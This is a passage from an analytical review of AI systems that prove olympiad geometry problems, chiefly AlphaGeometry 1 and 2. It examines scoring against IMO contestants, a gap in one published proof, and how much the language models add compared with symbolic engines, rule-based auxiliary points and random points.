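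AG2's language covers 44. Since AG1 could express only 33, at least nine of the 42 problems that AG2 solved were ones AG1 couldn't have attempted. That is more than half of the improvement from 27 to 42. The new engine, models and search still had to solve these problems, but they could only start once people had extended the language. Chervonyi and colleagues made four main additions:

| Addition | Example |
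|---|---|
| Questions that ask for a value | "Find the angle between AB and CD" |
| Linear equations of angles, ratios or distances | ∠CHS − ∠CSB = 90°, from Problem 3 of 2014 |
| Moving points | A circle that changes but always passes through a fixed point |
| Points that must meet three or more conditions | A triangle with incentre I such that IA = 2·IB |

The six problems that AG2 still can't express involve things like inequalities or a variable number of points. AG2 attempted the other 44 and solved all but Problem 6 of 2018 and Problem 6 of 2023. Chervonyi and colleagues link these failures to techniques that DDAR2 lacks, such as inversion, a transformation that can turn circles into lines. An elementary proof may exist, but it would be longer and need more auxiliary points.

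AG1's score also depends heavily on how hard the problems are:

| Test set | Solved by AG1 |
|---|---|
| 231 textbook exercises, regional olympiad problems and famous theorems | 98.7% |
| IMO-AG-30 | 83% |
| IMO-AG-50 | 54% |
| 409 olympiad problems with difficulty ratings | 43% |

The last figure comes from Duan and colleagues, who ran AG1 with a much smaller search than its developers had used, so it probably understates what AG1 can do. They also broke down the results by difficulty, using ratings from 1 (easy) to 7 (hard) given by users of a Chinese mathematics platform. AG1 solved 73% of the problems rated below 3, 18% of those between 4 and 5, and none of the 22 rated 6 or above. The problems in IMO-AG-30 have an average rating of 2.85, so by this measure most of them are fairly easy for olympiad problems.

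Chervonyi and colleagues tested AG2 on harder problems from the IMO shortlists of 2002–2022. They chose problems from the end of each shortlist, where the hardest ones are, that had never appeared at an IMO and that AG2's language could express. This gave 29 problems, which became 30 when translated into that language. AG2 solved 20 of the 30, or 67%, compared with 95% of the IMO problems that its language could express.

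### How far the human averages can be trusted

Contestants often get some of the seven points for a problem without solving it completely. Trinh and colleagues divided human scores by seven, so four points count as 0.57 of a problem. The programs get either 1 or 0 for each problem. The gold medallists' average of 25.9 out of 30 therefore means about six points per problem, not 26 complete solutions. Trinh and colleagues call the comparison between contestants and programs approximate.

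All-or-nothing scoring hurts a program that gets halfway, but it helps one that solves a reduced version of the problem. In the Lean community discussion, Heather Macbeth put AG1's result at "more like 21/32", while still calling it impressive. Macbeth objected to four of the 25 solved problems:

| Problem | Objection |
|---|---|
| 2003, Problem 4 | The translation kept only one direction of an "if and only if" |
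| 2004, Problem 5 | The same |
| 2005, Problem 5 | Contestants had to show that a certain point exists, but the translation gave AG1 the point |
| 2008, Problem 1 | AG1 solved one of the two halves, which counted as a whole problem |

Macbeth also listed five problems that were missing from the test set although AG1's language could plausibly express them. AG2 later solved four of the five.

AG1 deserves partial credit for the four disputed problems, since a contestant who proved only one direction of an "if and only if" would normally get some points. Myers would have given AG1 at most six points on the 2002 problem, which counts twice because the translation splits it into one problem for each of two angle bisectors. Splitting also turned the larger set's 45 IMO problems into 50. Chervonyi and colleagues don't explain how they counted human scores on the split problems.

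Trieu Trinh agreed in the same discussion that the comparison with people was imperfect. Trinh had meant it to give an intuitive sense of AG1's level and regretted that the press paid more attention to it than to the comparison with other programs.

Time limits are also hard to compare, because whether AG1 meets them depends on the hardware as well as the program. Contestants have four and a half hours for three problems, and Google DeepMind announced that AG1 solved its 25 problems within competition limits. AG1 had four graphics processors for each problem and 10,000 ordinary processors shared among all 30. Trinh and colleagues used the running times to calculate how many processors AG1 would need to solve each problem within the limit.

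AG2 also relies on trying many ideas. It needed auxiliary points to prove 26 of the 50 problems. Chervonyi and colleagues report that their models solve only two of these 26 when the program takes the single most likely suggestion, and nine when it tries 32 suggestions without further search. AG2 solves the rest by searching through thousands of figures, which no contestant could do.

The comparison with gold medallists is biased against the programs in one way. The IMO awards medals for total scores that include these same geometry problems, so people who happened to do well on them are more likely to have won gold.

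AG2 leads the average gold medallist by only 1.1 problems, and treating partial credit or split problems differently could change that margin. Still, IMO-AG-50 is a much fairer test than IMO-AG-30, because AG2 gets no credit for the six problems it can't read, while contestants can earn points on them. Scientific American's *Google’s AI Can Beat the Smartest High Schoolers in Math* notes that teams in India and China had already reached gold-medal level, but on a smaller subset of the problems.

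### Translating the problems

Chervonyi and colleagues at first translated problems for AG2 by hand, as Trinh had done for AG1. They then tested whether Gemini could do it.

The AlphaGeometry2 (AG2) team translated several dozen geometry problems into AG2's language by hand and used them as examples in a prompt. For each new problem, they asked Gemini for five translations and had it combine these into one. Gemini correctly formalised 33 of the 44 IMO problems that AG2's language can express, and it made almost no mistakes on the easier ones.

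With these translations alone, AG2 could have solved at most 33 of the 50 problems instead of 42, slightly fewer than the average silver medallist. Chervonyi and colleagues don't report a score for the whole process from ordinary language to proof. They also don't say whether their examples overlapped with the 44 test problems, though any overlap would have made the task easier.

Duan and colleagues had less success with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, when they built their own test set from more than 2,000 contest problems. Fewer than 20% were translated automatically and passed a numerical check. Only about half could be expressed as step-by-step constructions at all, and people had to correct many of the other translations by hand. The two results involve different models and geometry languages, but Gemini's task was also easier because people had already removed the problems that couldn't be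 translated.

AG2 also needs a diagram. AG1 places the points one after another, but that doesn't work for a triangle ABC with incentre I and IA = 2·IB. The position of I depends on the triangle, so the program has to find a triangle of the right shape. This step generally required a person's help until AG2's team automated it.

The automatic method treats drawing as an optimisation problem. It starts with rough positions for all the points and writes each exact condition as a function *f* that should equal zero, such as IA − 2·IB. It then moves the points to reduce a total penalty, which includes these two sums:

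Σ *f*² + Σ 1/(AB² + ε)

The first sum is zero when all the exact conditions hold. The second sum, over pairs of distinct points, becomes large when two points get too close, which keeps the figure from collapsing into a single point. The small number ε prevents division by zero. Further terms penalise violations of position conditions, such as the order of points on a line. Once the penalty is low enough, a second numerical method makes the figure precise. The program tries ten starting positions in parallel and starts again if they all fail. It found drawings for 43 of the 44 problems within an hour.

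### The 2024 and 2025 olympiads

A new olympiad problem is a more reliable test than an old one, because its solution can't be in the training data and the developers can't have adjusted their system to it. In 2024, Google DeepMind tested AG2 and AlphaProof on that year's olympiad problems, outside the official competition. People translated the problems by hand. Joseph Myers and the mathematician Timothy Gowers had agreed beforehand to judge the solutions, and they used the official marking rules, according to *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. AG2 solved the one geometry problem, Problem 4, within 19 seconds of receiving the translation and got all seven points. Together, the two systems scored 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal.

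Problem 4 starts with a triangle ABC, where AB < AC < BC, and its incentre I. X is a point on BC, other than C, such that the line through X parallel to AC touches the inscribed circle. Y is a point on BC, other than B, such that the line through Y parallel to AB touches the same circle. The line AI meets the circle through A, B and C again at P, and K and L are the midpoints of AC and AB. The task is to prove that ∠KIL + ∠YPX = 180°.

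The midpoints and the incentre have little to do with each other, so Chervonyi and colleagues would expect a typical contestant to use trigonometry or complex numbers. AG2 added one point, E, on the line BI with ∠AEB = 90°. We can see why this helps in four steps:

1. The line through Y is parallel to AB, so the angles that these two lines make with BC at Y and B add up to 180°. YI and BI bisect those angles, so ∠YIB = 90°. The triangles ABE and YBI therefore both have a right angle, and both have half of the triangle's angle at B, so they are similar.
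2. L is the midpoint of the longest side of the right-angled triangle ABE, so LA = LE, and ∠ALE equals the full angle at B.
3. P is equally far from I and C, a well-known fact about the incentre, and ∠IPC also equals the angle at B. The triangles ALE and IPC are therefore similar.
4. Comparing ratios of sides in these triangles and others like them gives ∠AIK = ∠XYP and ∠AIL = ∠YXP. Together, the two angles at I make ∠KIL. The two angles on the right are angles of triangle XYP, whose third angle is ∠YPX, so ∠KIL + ∠YPX = 180°.

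Without E, the engine has no direct way to connect the midpoint L with the incentre.

In 2025, AG2 started from the problem in ordinary language. Chervonyi and colleagues report in a single sentence, without the proof or a mark, that the automated system solved Problem 2, the geometry problem, in 20 seconds. The result shows that the system could handle a new problem without hand translation, but not how often it would. Neither problem was among the hardest, as Duan and colleagues give them difficulty ratings of 2.5 and 3.2 out of 7.

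### A gap in a published proof

Google DeepMind's announcement of AG1 described every solution as "checked and verified by computer". Evan Chen said that AG1's proofs, unlike those of earlier AI systems, didn't need human checks. In December 2025, Duan and colleagues reported that one of the 25 published proofs, for Problem 1 of 2020, contains a mistake.

The mistake is in step 9. The proof has established two equalities of angles:

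∠OPM = ∠ONM

∠ODE = ∠ONE

The proof concludes, in slightly different notation, that ∠OPM = ∠ODE. This follows only if ∠ONM = ∠ONE. These two angles start from the line NO, so they are equal only if M, N and E are collinear, which the proof never shows.

The three points probably lie on one line, at least in AG1's drawing, because otherwise the step should have failed the program's numerical check. The engine may have derived the collinearity and left it out of the printed proof, which would fit the unjustified steps that Sicca and colleagues found in AG1's output. Or it may have used the collinearity without deriving it, in which case AG1 never found a proof. Duan and colleagues suspect an implementation mistake and count AG1's score as 24.

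AG1 has no separate proof checker, so "verified" means something weaker for its proofs than for a proof in Lean. Duan and colleagues conclude that people need to check such proofs, and they had an IMO gold medallist check their own system's proofs for IMO-AG-30.

A program could do part of this work. Chervonyi and colleagues built a tool that checks one proof step at a time. It gives a fresh copy of the engine only the step's stated premises and rule, then tests whether the conclusion follows. Step 9 should fail this test because the collinearity isn't among its premises. However, they report using the tool only on proofs written by their language models, not on the engine's proofs.

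A fault in one of the 25 proofs doesn't make the others doubtful in the same way. Chen checked AG1's solutions to both geometry problems from 2000 and both from 2015, and recommended full marks for all four. Those marks would have given AG1 14 points in each year, enough for a bronze medal even if it solved no other problem.

### Style and creativity

Chen also praised AG1's proofs as "verifiable and clean". Trinh and colleagues are more reserved about their readability, because AG1 uses simpler tools than people do and so needs more steps. Its proof of Problem 3 of 2015 has 109 steps and three auxiliary points.

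The length of AG1's proofs is somewhat related to how hard people find the problems. The three solved problems with the lowest human scores also have the longest proofs. Trinh and colleagues found almost no correlation between proof length and human score among problems on which contestants averaged more than 3.5 points.

The claims for AG2 go further. Chervonyi and colleagues write that their geometry experts and IMO medallists see "superhuman creativity" in many of its solutions. Besides the point E, they discuss three examples:

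| Problem | What AG2 added | Why they find it remarkable |
|---|---|---|
| 2013, Problem 3 | The midpoint of one arc of a circle | One point is enough, and it breaks the symmetry of the figure |
| 2014, Problem 3 | Four reflected points | The proof uses only angles, where most people use ratios, trigonometry or inversion, and it gives a more general result |
| 2009 shortlist, G7 | 13 points | They knew of no earlier proof without computation or an argument by contradiction, and had not expected AG2 to solve it |

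These are good examples of unusual proofs, and the one for G7 may be the first of its kind. The evidence for "superhuman" is weak, though. Chervonyi and colleagues don't name the experts who made the judgment or describe any blind comparison of human and machine proofs. Gowers and Myers marked the 2024 solution for correctness, not creativity. Google DeepMind quotes Gowers praising a "non-obvious construction", but doesn't specify which of the four solved problems it came from.

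Some of the strangeness comes from the tools the engine lacks, such as trigonometry. A person who can use trigonometry on G7 has no reason to look for 13 extra points, but AG2 has no other way to solve it. The individual constructions are also mostly ordinary. Ning DY, a participant in the Lean community discussion, noticed that AG1's auxiliary points all seemed to come from the actions used to generate its random figures, or from direct combinations of them. Point E comes from one of the most common steps in school geometry, drawing a perpendicular from a point to a line, and AG2's achievement was to find the one perpendicular that made the rest of the proof routine.

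## How much of the success is due to the language model?

On AG1's 30 test problems, the engine alone solves 14 and the full system solves 25. The 11 extra problems are evidence that auxiliary points help, but not that a language model has to choose them. To measure the model's contribution, we need to know how many problems the engine solves with points from a simpler source, such as a list of hints or a random generator.

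### The comparisons in the AG1 paper

Trinh and colleagues tested the engine with and without several kinds of help:

| System | Solved out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Deductive database alone | 7 |
| Deductive database with hand-written hints | 9 |
| Full engine, including algebraic reasoning | 14 |
| Full engine with points suggested by GPT-4 | 15 |
| Full engine with hand-written hints | 18 |
| AG1 | 25 |

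Algebraic reasoning doubled the number of problems solved without adding any new points to the diagrams. Adding the language model solved 11 more. Trinh and colleagues also tested a version that replaced the language model with 18 hints for adding points, which Chou, Gao and Zhang had written for their own program. This version ran on 250 parallel processes for an hour and a half to match AG1's computing power, and AG1 solved seven more problems than it did. GPT-4, a general-purpose OpenAI model, added only one problem when it replaced AG1's language model, even with detailed instructions and worked examples in its prompt.

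The gap is smaller on easier problems. On AG1's larger test set of 231 problems, Li and colleagues list AG1's engine alone as solving 198. Adding the hints raises this to 213, and replacing the hints with the language model raises it to 228, so each change gains 15 problems.

Soon after AG1 came out, a commenter on an internet forum used the 231-problem results to argue that the network had contributed relatively little. The commenter thought that these problems were easy for search at computer scale, that AG1's team was the first to put serious engineering into it, and that similar effort on something other than a neural network might have done just as well. Someone replied that the difference was bigger on IMO problems, 18 against 25, but that the model might be overfitted (too closely adapted to the test).

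There isn't much evidence for overfitting. The training data contained none of the 30 problems, and Trinh and colleagues used default or round-number training settings without tuning them. But the commenter overrated the version with hints by placing it just below silver-medal level. It scored 18, which is below even the average bronze medallist's 19.3.

On the day of publication, Junyan Xu compared olympiad geometry to chess, because there are rather few sensible moves at each step, and called AG1's success "stunning" (Lean Zulip Chat Archive, 2024). But if the sensible moves really are few, a simple rule might find many of them without any training.

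### Wu's method

Wu's method avoids the choice of points altogether by working with equations. Take the altitude theorem again, with B at (0, 0), C at (*c*, 0), A at (*u*, *v*) and H at (*x*, *y*). Two lines are perpendicular when the product of their horizontal parts and the product of their vertical parts add up to zero, so BH ⊥ AC and CH ⊥ AB become

*x*(*u* − *c*) + *yv* = 0

(*x* − *c*)*u* + *yv* = 0

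Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves *c*(*x* − *u*) = 0, which is the condition for AH ⊥ BC. AG1's engine needs an extra point to prove this theorem, but the algebraic proof takes only one subtraction. On larger problems, Wu's method first rearranges the equations so that each one introduces a single new unknown. It then removes the unknowns from the conclusion one at a time, using a procedure much like long division. If the remainder is zero, the conclusion holds, except possibly in figures where one of the factors used in the divisions is zero. The method also lists these exceptions, which are typically degenerate cases such as two points coinciding.

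Trinh and colleagues reported that Wu's method solved ten of the 30 problems. In April 2024, Sinha and colleagues translated the problems by hand for JGEX, an existing geometry program that includes Wu's method, and solved 15 of the 26 it could express. A laptop solved 14 of them within five seconds each and the other in three minutes. On the problems it failed to solve, it ran out of memory within five minutes, so a 48-hour limit like the one in the AG1 paper wouldn't have helped. Sinha and colleagues don't explain why they solved five more than Trinh and colleagues, who seem to have used the same software, but the translations may account for the difference.

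Wu's method and AG1's engine together solve 21 problems, counting a problem as solved if either succeeds. Wu's method and the full AG1 together solve 27, because Wu's method also solves Problem 3 of 2021 and the half of Problem 1 of 2008 that AG1 missed. These totals imply that Wu's method solves five of the 11 problems for which AG1's engine needed the language model. Only the remaining six could not be solved by either of the older techniques.

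Sinha and colleagues call their combination the first fully symbolic baseline to rival a silver medallist, although it solves 21 problems, almost two below the silver average of 22.9. This result is a good measure of how many of these theorems a computer can prove without learning, but it doesn't test how well the language model chooses auxiliary points, because Wu's method doesn't use any. Wu's method also doesn't produce the readable proofs that AG1's developers wanted.

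### Random points

Duan and colleagues ran a more direct test in December 2025. They wrote their own engine, which solves 15 of the 30 problems alone. When it fails, the program adds a point to the figure by applying a random construction, such as the third corner of an equilateral triangle, to randomly chosen objects. After several rounds of this, it runs the engine on the enlarged figure. If there is still no proof, it starts again from the original problem. With up to 4,096 attempts per problem and no neural network, the program solved 25 of the 30.

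This matches AG1's published score, or beats it by one if we leave out the disputed proof of Problem 1 of 2020, as Duan and colleagues do. The result surprised them, and it is much better than the 18 that Trinh and colleagues got with hints. The hints were probably too narrow, since each one applies only when a figure contains a particular pattern. One, for instance, adds the midpoint of AD when the figure has the midpoints of AB and CD. The number of attempts doesn't explain the difference, because at the 43 seconds per run that Duan and colleagues measured for AG1's engine, 250 processes could make about 30,000 attempts in an hour and a half.

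Duan and colleagues then improved on random choice with HAGeo, which mainly looks for points that lie on a line or circle that isn't part of their definition. For example, in a triangle ABC with orthocentre H, the midpoint of AH lies on the line AH by definition. It also lies on the circle through the midpoints of the three sides, so HAGeo treats it as a candidate. The program finds such coincidences by measuring the drawing that the engine already needs for its own checks.

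Other candidates include points where at least three lines or circles meet, and reflections or feet of perpendiculars that land on another line. HAGeo also keeps some random constructions, and it can give a second name to an existing point where several lines and circles cross. In each attempt, it makes six rounds of random choices from these candidates. HAGeo solved 28 of the 30 problems this way.

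One of the 28 is Problem 6 of 2008, which AG1 failed to solve. It involves the inscribed circles of two triangles and a circle that touches the four lines along the sides of a quadrilateral. HAGeo's proof adds only two points, both feet of perpendiculars. According to *GenesisGeo*, AG2 used more than ten auxiliary points, and the *GenesisGeo* team also found a proof with two. A long list of unusual points in an AG2 proof is therefore not good evidence that the problem required them.

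HAGeo also solved the 2024 and 2025 olympiad geometry problems within 20 seconds each, on a machine with 64 processor cores. AG2 solved both in about the same time, so these problems don't show an advantage for its language models.

### Results on 409 problems

Thirty problems are too few to separate methods that score 24 and 25. On their larger set of 409, Duan and colleagues compared AG1 with random points and HAGeo at 2,048 attempts per problem, and then gave the last two 8,192 attempts:

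| Difficulty | Problems | AG1 | Random, 2,048 | HAGeo, 2,048 | Random, 8,192 | HAGeo, 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 161 | 118 | 127 | 141 | 128 | 149 |
| 3–4 | 112 | 44 | 62 | 87 | 69 | 93 |
| 4–5 | 71 | 13 | 13 | 29 | 18 | 36 |
| 5–6 | 43 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| 6–7 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 409 | 177 | 204 | 263 | 218 | 287 |

At 2,048 attempts, using random points solves 27 more problems than AG1, all in the two easiest groups. The two methods score the same on problems rated 4 or higher.

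The comparison between random points and HAGeo is the best controlled in the table, because both use the same engine and the same number of attempts. At 2,048 attempts, HAGeo solves 59 more problems than the random method. Giving the random method four times as many attempts adds only 14. Choosing good points therefore matters more than trying many of them. A language model is used for the same reason, but HAGeo chooses points with a short list of rules.

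### What the comparison with AG1 leaves open

Besides getting their points from different sources, AG1 and the random method differ in their engines and in how they add points. Duan and colleagues' engine is about 24 times as fast as AG1's, can handle two names for the same point, and proves one more of the 30 problems on its own. The random method can also add six points before it runs the engine, while AG1 adds them one by one.

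Duan and colleagues also gave AG1 a much smaller search on the 409 problems than its developers had used. They kept 16 figures per round instead of 512 and stopped after eight rounds instead of 16, though they let the model make 64 suggestions per figure instead of 32. This allows at most 7,232 engine runs per problem, compared with about 230,000 in the original search. They chose these settings to fit a time limit of an hour and a half on 64 cores. At 43 seconds per run, the original search could have taken up to 43 hours on the same machine.

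Even so, AG1's search could make more engine runs than the 2,048 attempts given to the random method, so a shortage of attempts can't be the whole explanation. AG1's slow engine may also have run out of time. Duan and colleagues stopped each engine run after 60 seconds. If this limit also applied to AG1's engine, which averages 43 seconds even on the original figures, many runs on figures with extra points would have ended before reaching the closure. A run could then have failed even when AG1's model had suggested the right point.

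A second test of AG1 suggests that the settings matter a lot. *GenesisGeo* reports that AG1 solved 112 problems from the same set of 409, 65 fewer than Duan and colleagues found. It leaves out five problems that AG1's language can't express, but that is too few to explain the difference. The *GenesisGeo* team kept 512 figures per round for four rounds, with a limit of one hour. That search could need almost 34,000 engine runs of 43 seconds each, and 64 cores could finish only about 5,400 of them in an hour. AG1 would usually have run out of time in the third round. These scores are therefore a poor measure of the model, because they depend heavily on how much of the search the slow engine can finish.

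This objection is weaker for the original 30 problems. AG1's score of 24 appears to come from its published proofs, so AG1 had its full search and thousands of processors. Adding random points still did as well, with at most 4,096 attempts. The better engine could still explain this, but then the engine made up for the lack of a model, which is close to what the forum commenter predicted.

### AG2 with and without its models

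AG2 solves 42 of the 50 problems in IMO-AG-50, against 16 for its engine alone. How many of the other 26 it solves depends heavily on how many suggestions it can try. Chervonyi and colleagues report the following results, with the last two rows worked out from their total scores:

| How AG2 chooses points | Solved out of 26 |
|---|---|
| The model's single most likely suggestion | 2 |
| 32 random samples from the model, no search tree | 9 |
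| One search tree | 22 |
| Full system | 26 |

(The full system gets 26 out of 26 by definition, because these are the problems it solved with auxiliary points.)

The model's first choice is usually wrong, or at least not enough. But solving nine problems with 32 samples each is a good result, and hard to explain if the model were guessing at random. Solving 13 more with a search tree can take thousands of engine runs. Both parts contribute: the model makes useful points likely enough to turn up, and the search gives them many chances to appear. Chervonyi and colleagues don't report how many problems random constructions would solve with the same 32 attempts, which would make the model's share of the success much clearer.

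The early training results are harder to interpret. After only 250 training steps, the AG2 model solved 27 problems, 11 more than the engine alone. The best single-tree result is 38, so all the later training gained about as much as those first steps. AG1 still solved 21 of its 30 problems when trained on a fifth of its theorems.

The useful constructions may be common ones, such as midpoints and feet of perpendiculars, which a model can learn from a small sample. Or the search may work even with fairly poor suggestions, provided they follow the rules of the language. Replacing the model's suggestions with random valid constructions would be the natural way to tell these explanations apart, but the AG2 paper doesn't include that test.

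### The same engine with points from different sources

The *GenesisGeo* team supplied something close to that test. They wrote their own version of HAGeo's method for choosing points and combined it with several engines, including AG2's. On the original 30 problems, we can put their results beside the ones that Chervonyi and colleagues report:

| AG2's engine with | Solved out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No extra points | 15 |
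| HAGeo-style points, no language model | 25 |
| One language model, one search tree | 28 |
| Full system | 30 |

This is probably the best available estimate of what AG2's models contribute. The models and their search solve all 15 problems that the engine can't, but ten of those could be solved without them. That leaves a contribution of five problems for the full system and three for a single tree. The searches are roughly similar in size, with up to 8,192 attempts for the HAGeo-style method and up to 9,248 engine runs for AG2's best single tree. But the two teams used different hardware and time limits, so a difference of three problems is weak evidence.

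The language models may matter more on the other 20 problems of IMO-AG-50. AG2's engine alone solves only one of them, while a single search tree solves 10 and the full system solves 12. Nobody seems to have tried random or HAGeo-style points on these problems, many of which use parts of the geometry language that AG1 lacked.

*GenesisGeo* also compares both methods on its own engine:

| Points from | 30 IMO problems | 95 IMO problems | 409 problems |
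|---|---|---|---|
| No source | 16 | 2 | 103 |
| HAGeo-style rules, 8,192 attempts | 26 | 59 | 270 |
| Language model trained on text | 28 | 59 | 270 |

The model solves two more problems than the heuristics on the smallest set and the same number on the other two. The version that also trained on diagrams does slightly better on all three. *GenesisGeo* warns that the search budgets aren't directly comparable, since the model's search tree could examine nearly 34,000 figures, while each heuristic attempt adds several points at once. Its model also trained on a million problems, compared with about 300 million theorems for AG2's, so a better-trained model might have outperformed the heuristics more clearly.

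Changing the engine had a larger effect than replacing the HAGeo-style rules with the language model. With those rules and 8,192 attempts, AG2's engine solves 231 of the 409 problems, a recent version of Newclid solves 249, and *GenesisGeo*'s engine solves 270. *GenesisGeo* attributes this lead mainly to its engine's stronger set of rules, including some for circles and secant lines.

Deduction engines have also become better at solving problems without extra points. AG1's engine solved 14 of the 30 problems this way. *Aristotle* (2025), which describes a system for proving olympiad-level theorems, reports that its geometry engine, Yuclid, solves 17 in about 0.4 seconds on a single processor core, starting from prepared drawings. Better hand-built deduction therefore solves three of the 11 problems for which AG1 needed its language model.

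None of this makes training useless. Li and colleagues compared different models on their own engine, Euclidea:

| Points from | 30 IMO problems | 231 easier problems |
|---|---|---|
| No source | 16 | 207 |
| GPT-4o, with instructions | 17 | 213 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with instructions | 17 | 213 |
| Model trained on 100,000 synthetic problems | 22 | 223 |

The two general-purpose models typically succeeded only where one extra point was enough. The trained model gained six IMO problems on the same engine, so it had learned something that a description of the language and a general knowledge of mathematics didn't provide. But Li and colleagues didn't test random points, and the general-purpose models may even have done worse than random choice. On Duan and colleagues' engine, adding random points raised the number of problems solved from 15 to 25.

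The evidence for the language model is therefore strongest in comparison with a system that adds no extra points, and weakest in comparison with one that combines a good set of rules with a fast engine. On the original 30 problems, most of what AG1's model achieved no longer requires a neural network, so the rise from 14 to 25 problems solved doesn't measure what only a trained model could do. AG1 did beat every baseline that existed in January 2024, when HAGeo was not yet available for comparison.

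### Can the model write proofs without the engine?

Chervonyi and colleagues also tested AG2's language models without the engine. The models train on whole proofs, so the team had them write complete proofs of the IMO problems, with 32 samples per problem. A program then checked each step separately.

The models couldn't produce complete proofs. They made very few grammatical mistakes, and Chervonyi and colleagues describe most of the steps as valid, meaning either fully verified or "correct but unverified". An unverified step is a weak success because, by the paper's definition, its conclusion doesn't follow from the stated premises under the rule it names. It may be true of the figure without being a step in a proof. Small and large models performed similarly, as they did when they only had to suggest points.

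A long proof is also likely to contain an error even if most of its steps are valid. AG1's solution to Problem 3 of 2015 has 109 steps. If each step had a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, the proof would be right about a third of the time. At 95%, the chance would be about one in 270. A deduction engine doesn't accumulate errors like this, provided its rules and code are sound.

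General-purpose models did no better on the same kind of test. GPT-4 solved none of AG1's 30 problems when it had to write full proofs in ordinary language, and Chervonyi and colleagues report that OpenAI's o1 and a reasoning version of Gemini solved none of AG2's 50. These models are now old, so their scores don't indicate what later ones can do.

Chervonyi and colleagues conclude that their experiment supports the idea that language models could eventually work without external tools, though they expect tools to remain essential until models are faster and no longer hallucinate. This reading is generous, because the engine alone solved 16 problems in their test and the model alone finished none.

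## How do later systems that use human problems or text compare?

AG1 trained on neither human problems nor human proofs. Several later geometry provers use human material, so their results may show whether it helps. Developers can use existing olympiad problems as training examples or to steer the program that generates new ones. They can also start from a language model already trained on human-written text. Most of these teams did both, which makes the effects hard to separate.

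### Steering the generator with olympiad problems

*Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes TongGeometry, a system from the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence and Peking University with a generator much like AG1's. AG1 chose its construction steps uniformly at random, whereas TongGeometry guides the choice with statistics from 196 existing olympiad problems. It also saves promising partial figures and builds on them later.

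The search used 10,368 processor cores for 30 days, about as much computing as AG1's 100,000 processors for three days. It produced 6.7 billion theorems that need auxiliary points, while AG1 had 9 million. The gap is smaller than these totals suggest because Zhang and colleagues count a theorem again for each different conclusion. The 6.7 billion come from about 71 million distinct combinations of a problem figure and its auxiliary points, which is still at least about eight times as many as AG1 can have had. About 61% of the theorems are symmetric, while most of AG1's are not. Zhang and colleagues don't report a run without the guiding statistics, so some of the improvement may come from their engine.

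The team submitted ten of TongGeometry's problems to two contests in 2024. One became the only geometry problem in the Beijing round of China's National High School Mathematics League, and two reached the shortlist of the US Ersatz Math Olympiad. The Star's *Chinese AI goes next level in geometry* (2026) overstates this by reporting that all three appeared in the contests. An IMO gold medallist and a student member of the Chinese national team had examined the candidate problems by hand, and the American organiser rewrote several of the statements.

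To solve problems, TongGeometry uses two pre-trained language models that the team fine-tuned on the generated theorems. One suggests auxiliary points, and the other estimates how many steps remain. Zhang and colleagues compared the system with AG1 on IMO-AG-30 and on a new set of 225 olympiad problems:

| System | IMO-AG-30 | 225 olympiad problems |
|---|---|---|
| AG1's engine alone | 14 | 74 |
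| AG1 | 25 | 102 |
| TongGeometry's engine alone | 18 | 101 |
| TongGeometry | 30 | 183 |

On the smaller set, TongGeometry's models add 12 problems to the number its engine solves alone, and AG1's model adds 11 to its own engine's total. On the larger set, they add 82 and 28 respectively. This is the best sign so far that human problems help. But the 225 problems in the larger set come from the same pool as the 196 that supplied the statistics (the team presumably split some of them). Although none of the test problems was in the training data, the statistics had steered the generator towards similar figures. A fair test would need problems from another source.

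TongGeometry's solution to Problem 4 of 2024 is also closer than AG2's to what people do. AG2 added E, the foot of a perpendicular, while TongGeometry added Z, the reflection of A in the incentre I, which is also in the official solution. Reflection in I maps the inscribed circle to itself and swaps parallel tangents. It therefore sends AC to the tangent through X and AB to the tangent through Y, so these tangents meet at Z. Since K, I and L are the midpoints of AC, AZ and AB, the lines IK and IL are parallel to ZC and ZB, which gives ∠KIL = ∠CZB. The engine then shows that C, Y, Z and P lie on one circle and B, X, Z and P on another, which relates the angles at Z to those of triangle XYP. The proof is elegant, but we can't conclude much from one problem, especially since reflections are among the constructions that AG1's model suggests most readily.

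*Seed-Prover* (2025) describes Seed-Geometry, ByteDance's redesign of TongGeometry. ByteDance's researchers drew their statistics from more than 20 years of contests and generated 230 million problems in just over a week. They started from a model already trained on large amounts of code and mathematics. The model receives the figure but not the goal, so it can only learn which points tend to be useful in a given figure. HAGeo's rules also choose points without using the goal, whereas AG2's designers gave their models extra facts about the goal.

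Seed-Geometry solves 43 of the 50 problems in IMO-AG-50, one more than AG2. The ByteDance team also tested it on 39 hard shortlist problems, because they thought AG2's shortlist test had left out many of the hard ones. Seed-Geometry solved 22 and AG2 solved 19, although AG2 had not attempted some of them. TongGeometry needed its second model, which estimates the remaining steps, to solve the last two of the 30 problems. The ByteDance team dropped this kind of model from Seed-Geometry because its errors could make the search worse.

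### Random figures and a pre-trained model

GenesisGeo and Euclid-Omni generate their theorems for olympiad proofs without using human problems, but both start from models already trained on human text. In principle, they are better evidence than TongGeometry of what that text contributes.

| | GenesisGeo | Euclid-Omni |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Qwen3-VL, 2 billion parameters, trained on text and images | Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion parameters, specialised in mathematics |
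| Synthetic problems | 1 million | 100,000 |
| Figures kept per round | 512 | 128 |
| Engine alone, IMO-AG-30 | 16 | 16 |
| Full system, IMO-AG-30 | 29 | 22 |

The larger model, which also specialises in mathematics, did worse than GenesisGeo. This is some evidence against the idea that more mathematical text makes a better geometry prover, but GenesisGeo also had ten times as many problems, a wider search and an engine written in C++ rather than Python.

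Neither team trained the same model from random weights on the same problems. The *GenesisGeo* team compared versions with and without "pre-training", but by this they meant a first round of training on their own synthetic proofs. Leaving out that round lowered the score from 29 to 27, which doesn't show whether human text helps. The closest thing to a controlled test is still AG2's comparison, in which pre-training on mathematics made no clear difference.

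Li and colleagues present Euclid-Omni's small training set as evidence of data efficiency. Pre-training may be one reason for that efficiency. But one AG2 model was already useful after 64,000 examples, and it was probably trained from scratch, so learning from few examples may not require human text.

Li and colleagues sampled construction steps uniformly, as AG1's developers did, and suggest using statistics from existing problems as a future improvement. Adding those statistics to Euclid-Omni and changing nothing else would be a useful experiment, because it would test the effect of human problems separately from that of human text.

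### InternGeometry's 13,000 examples

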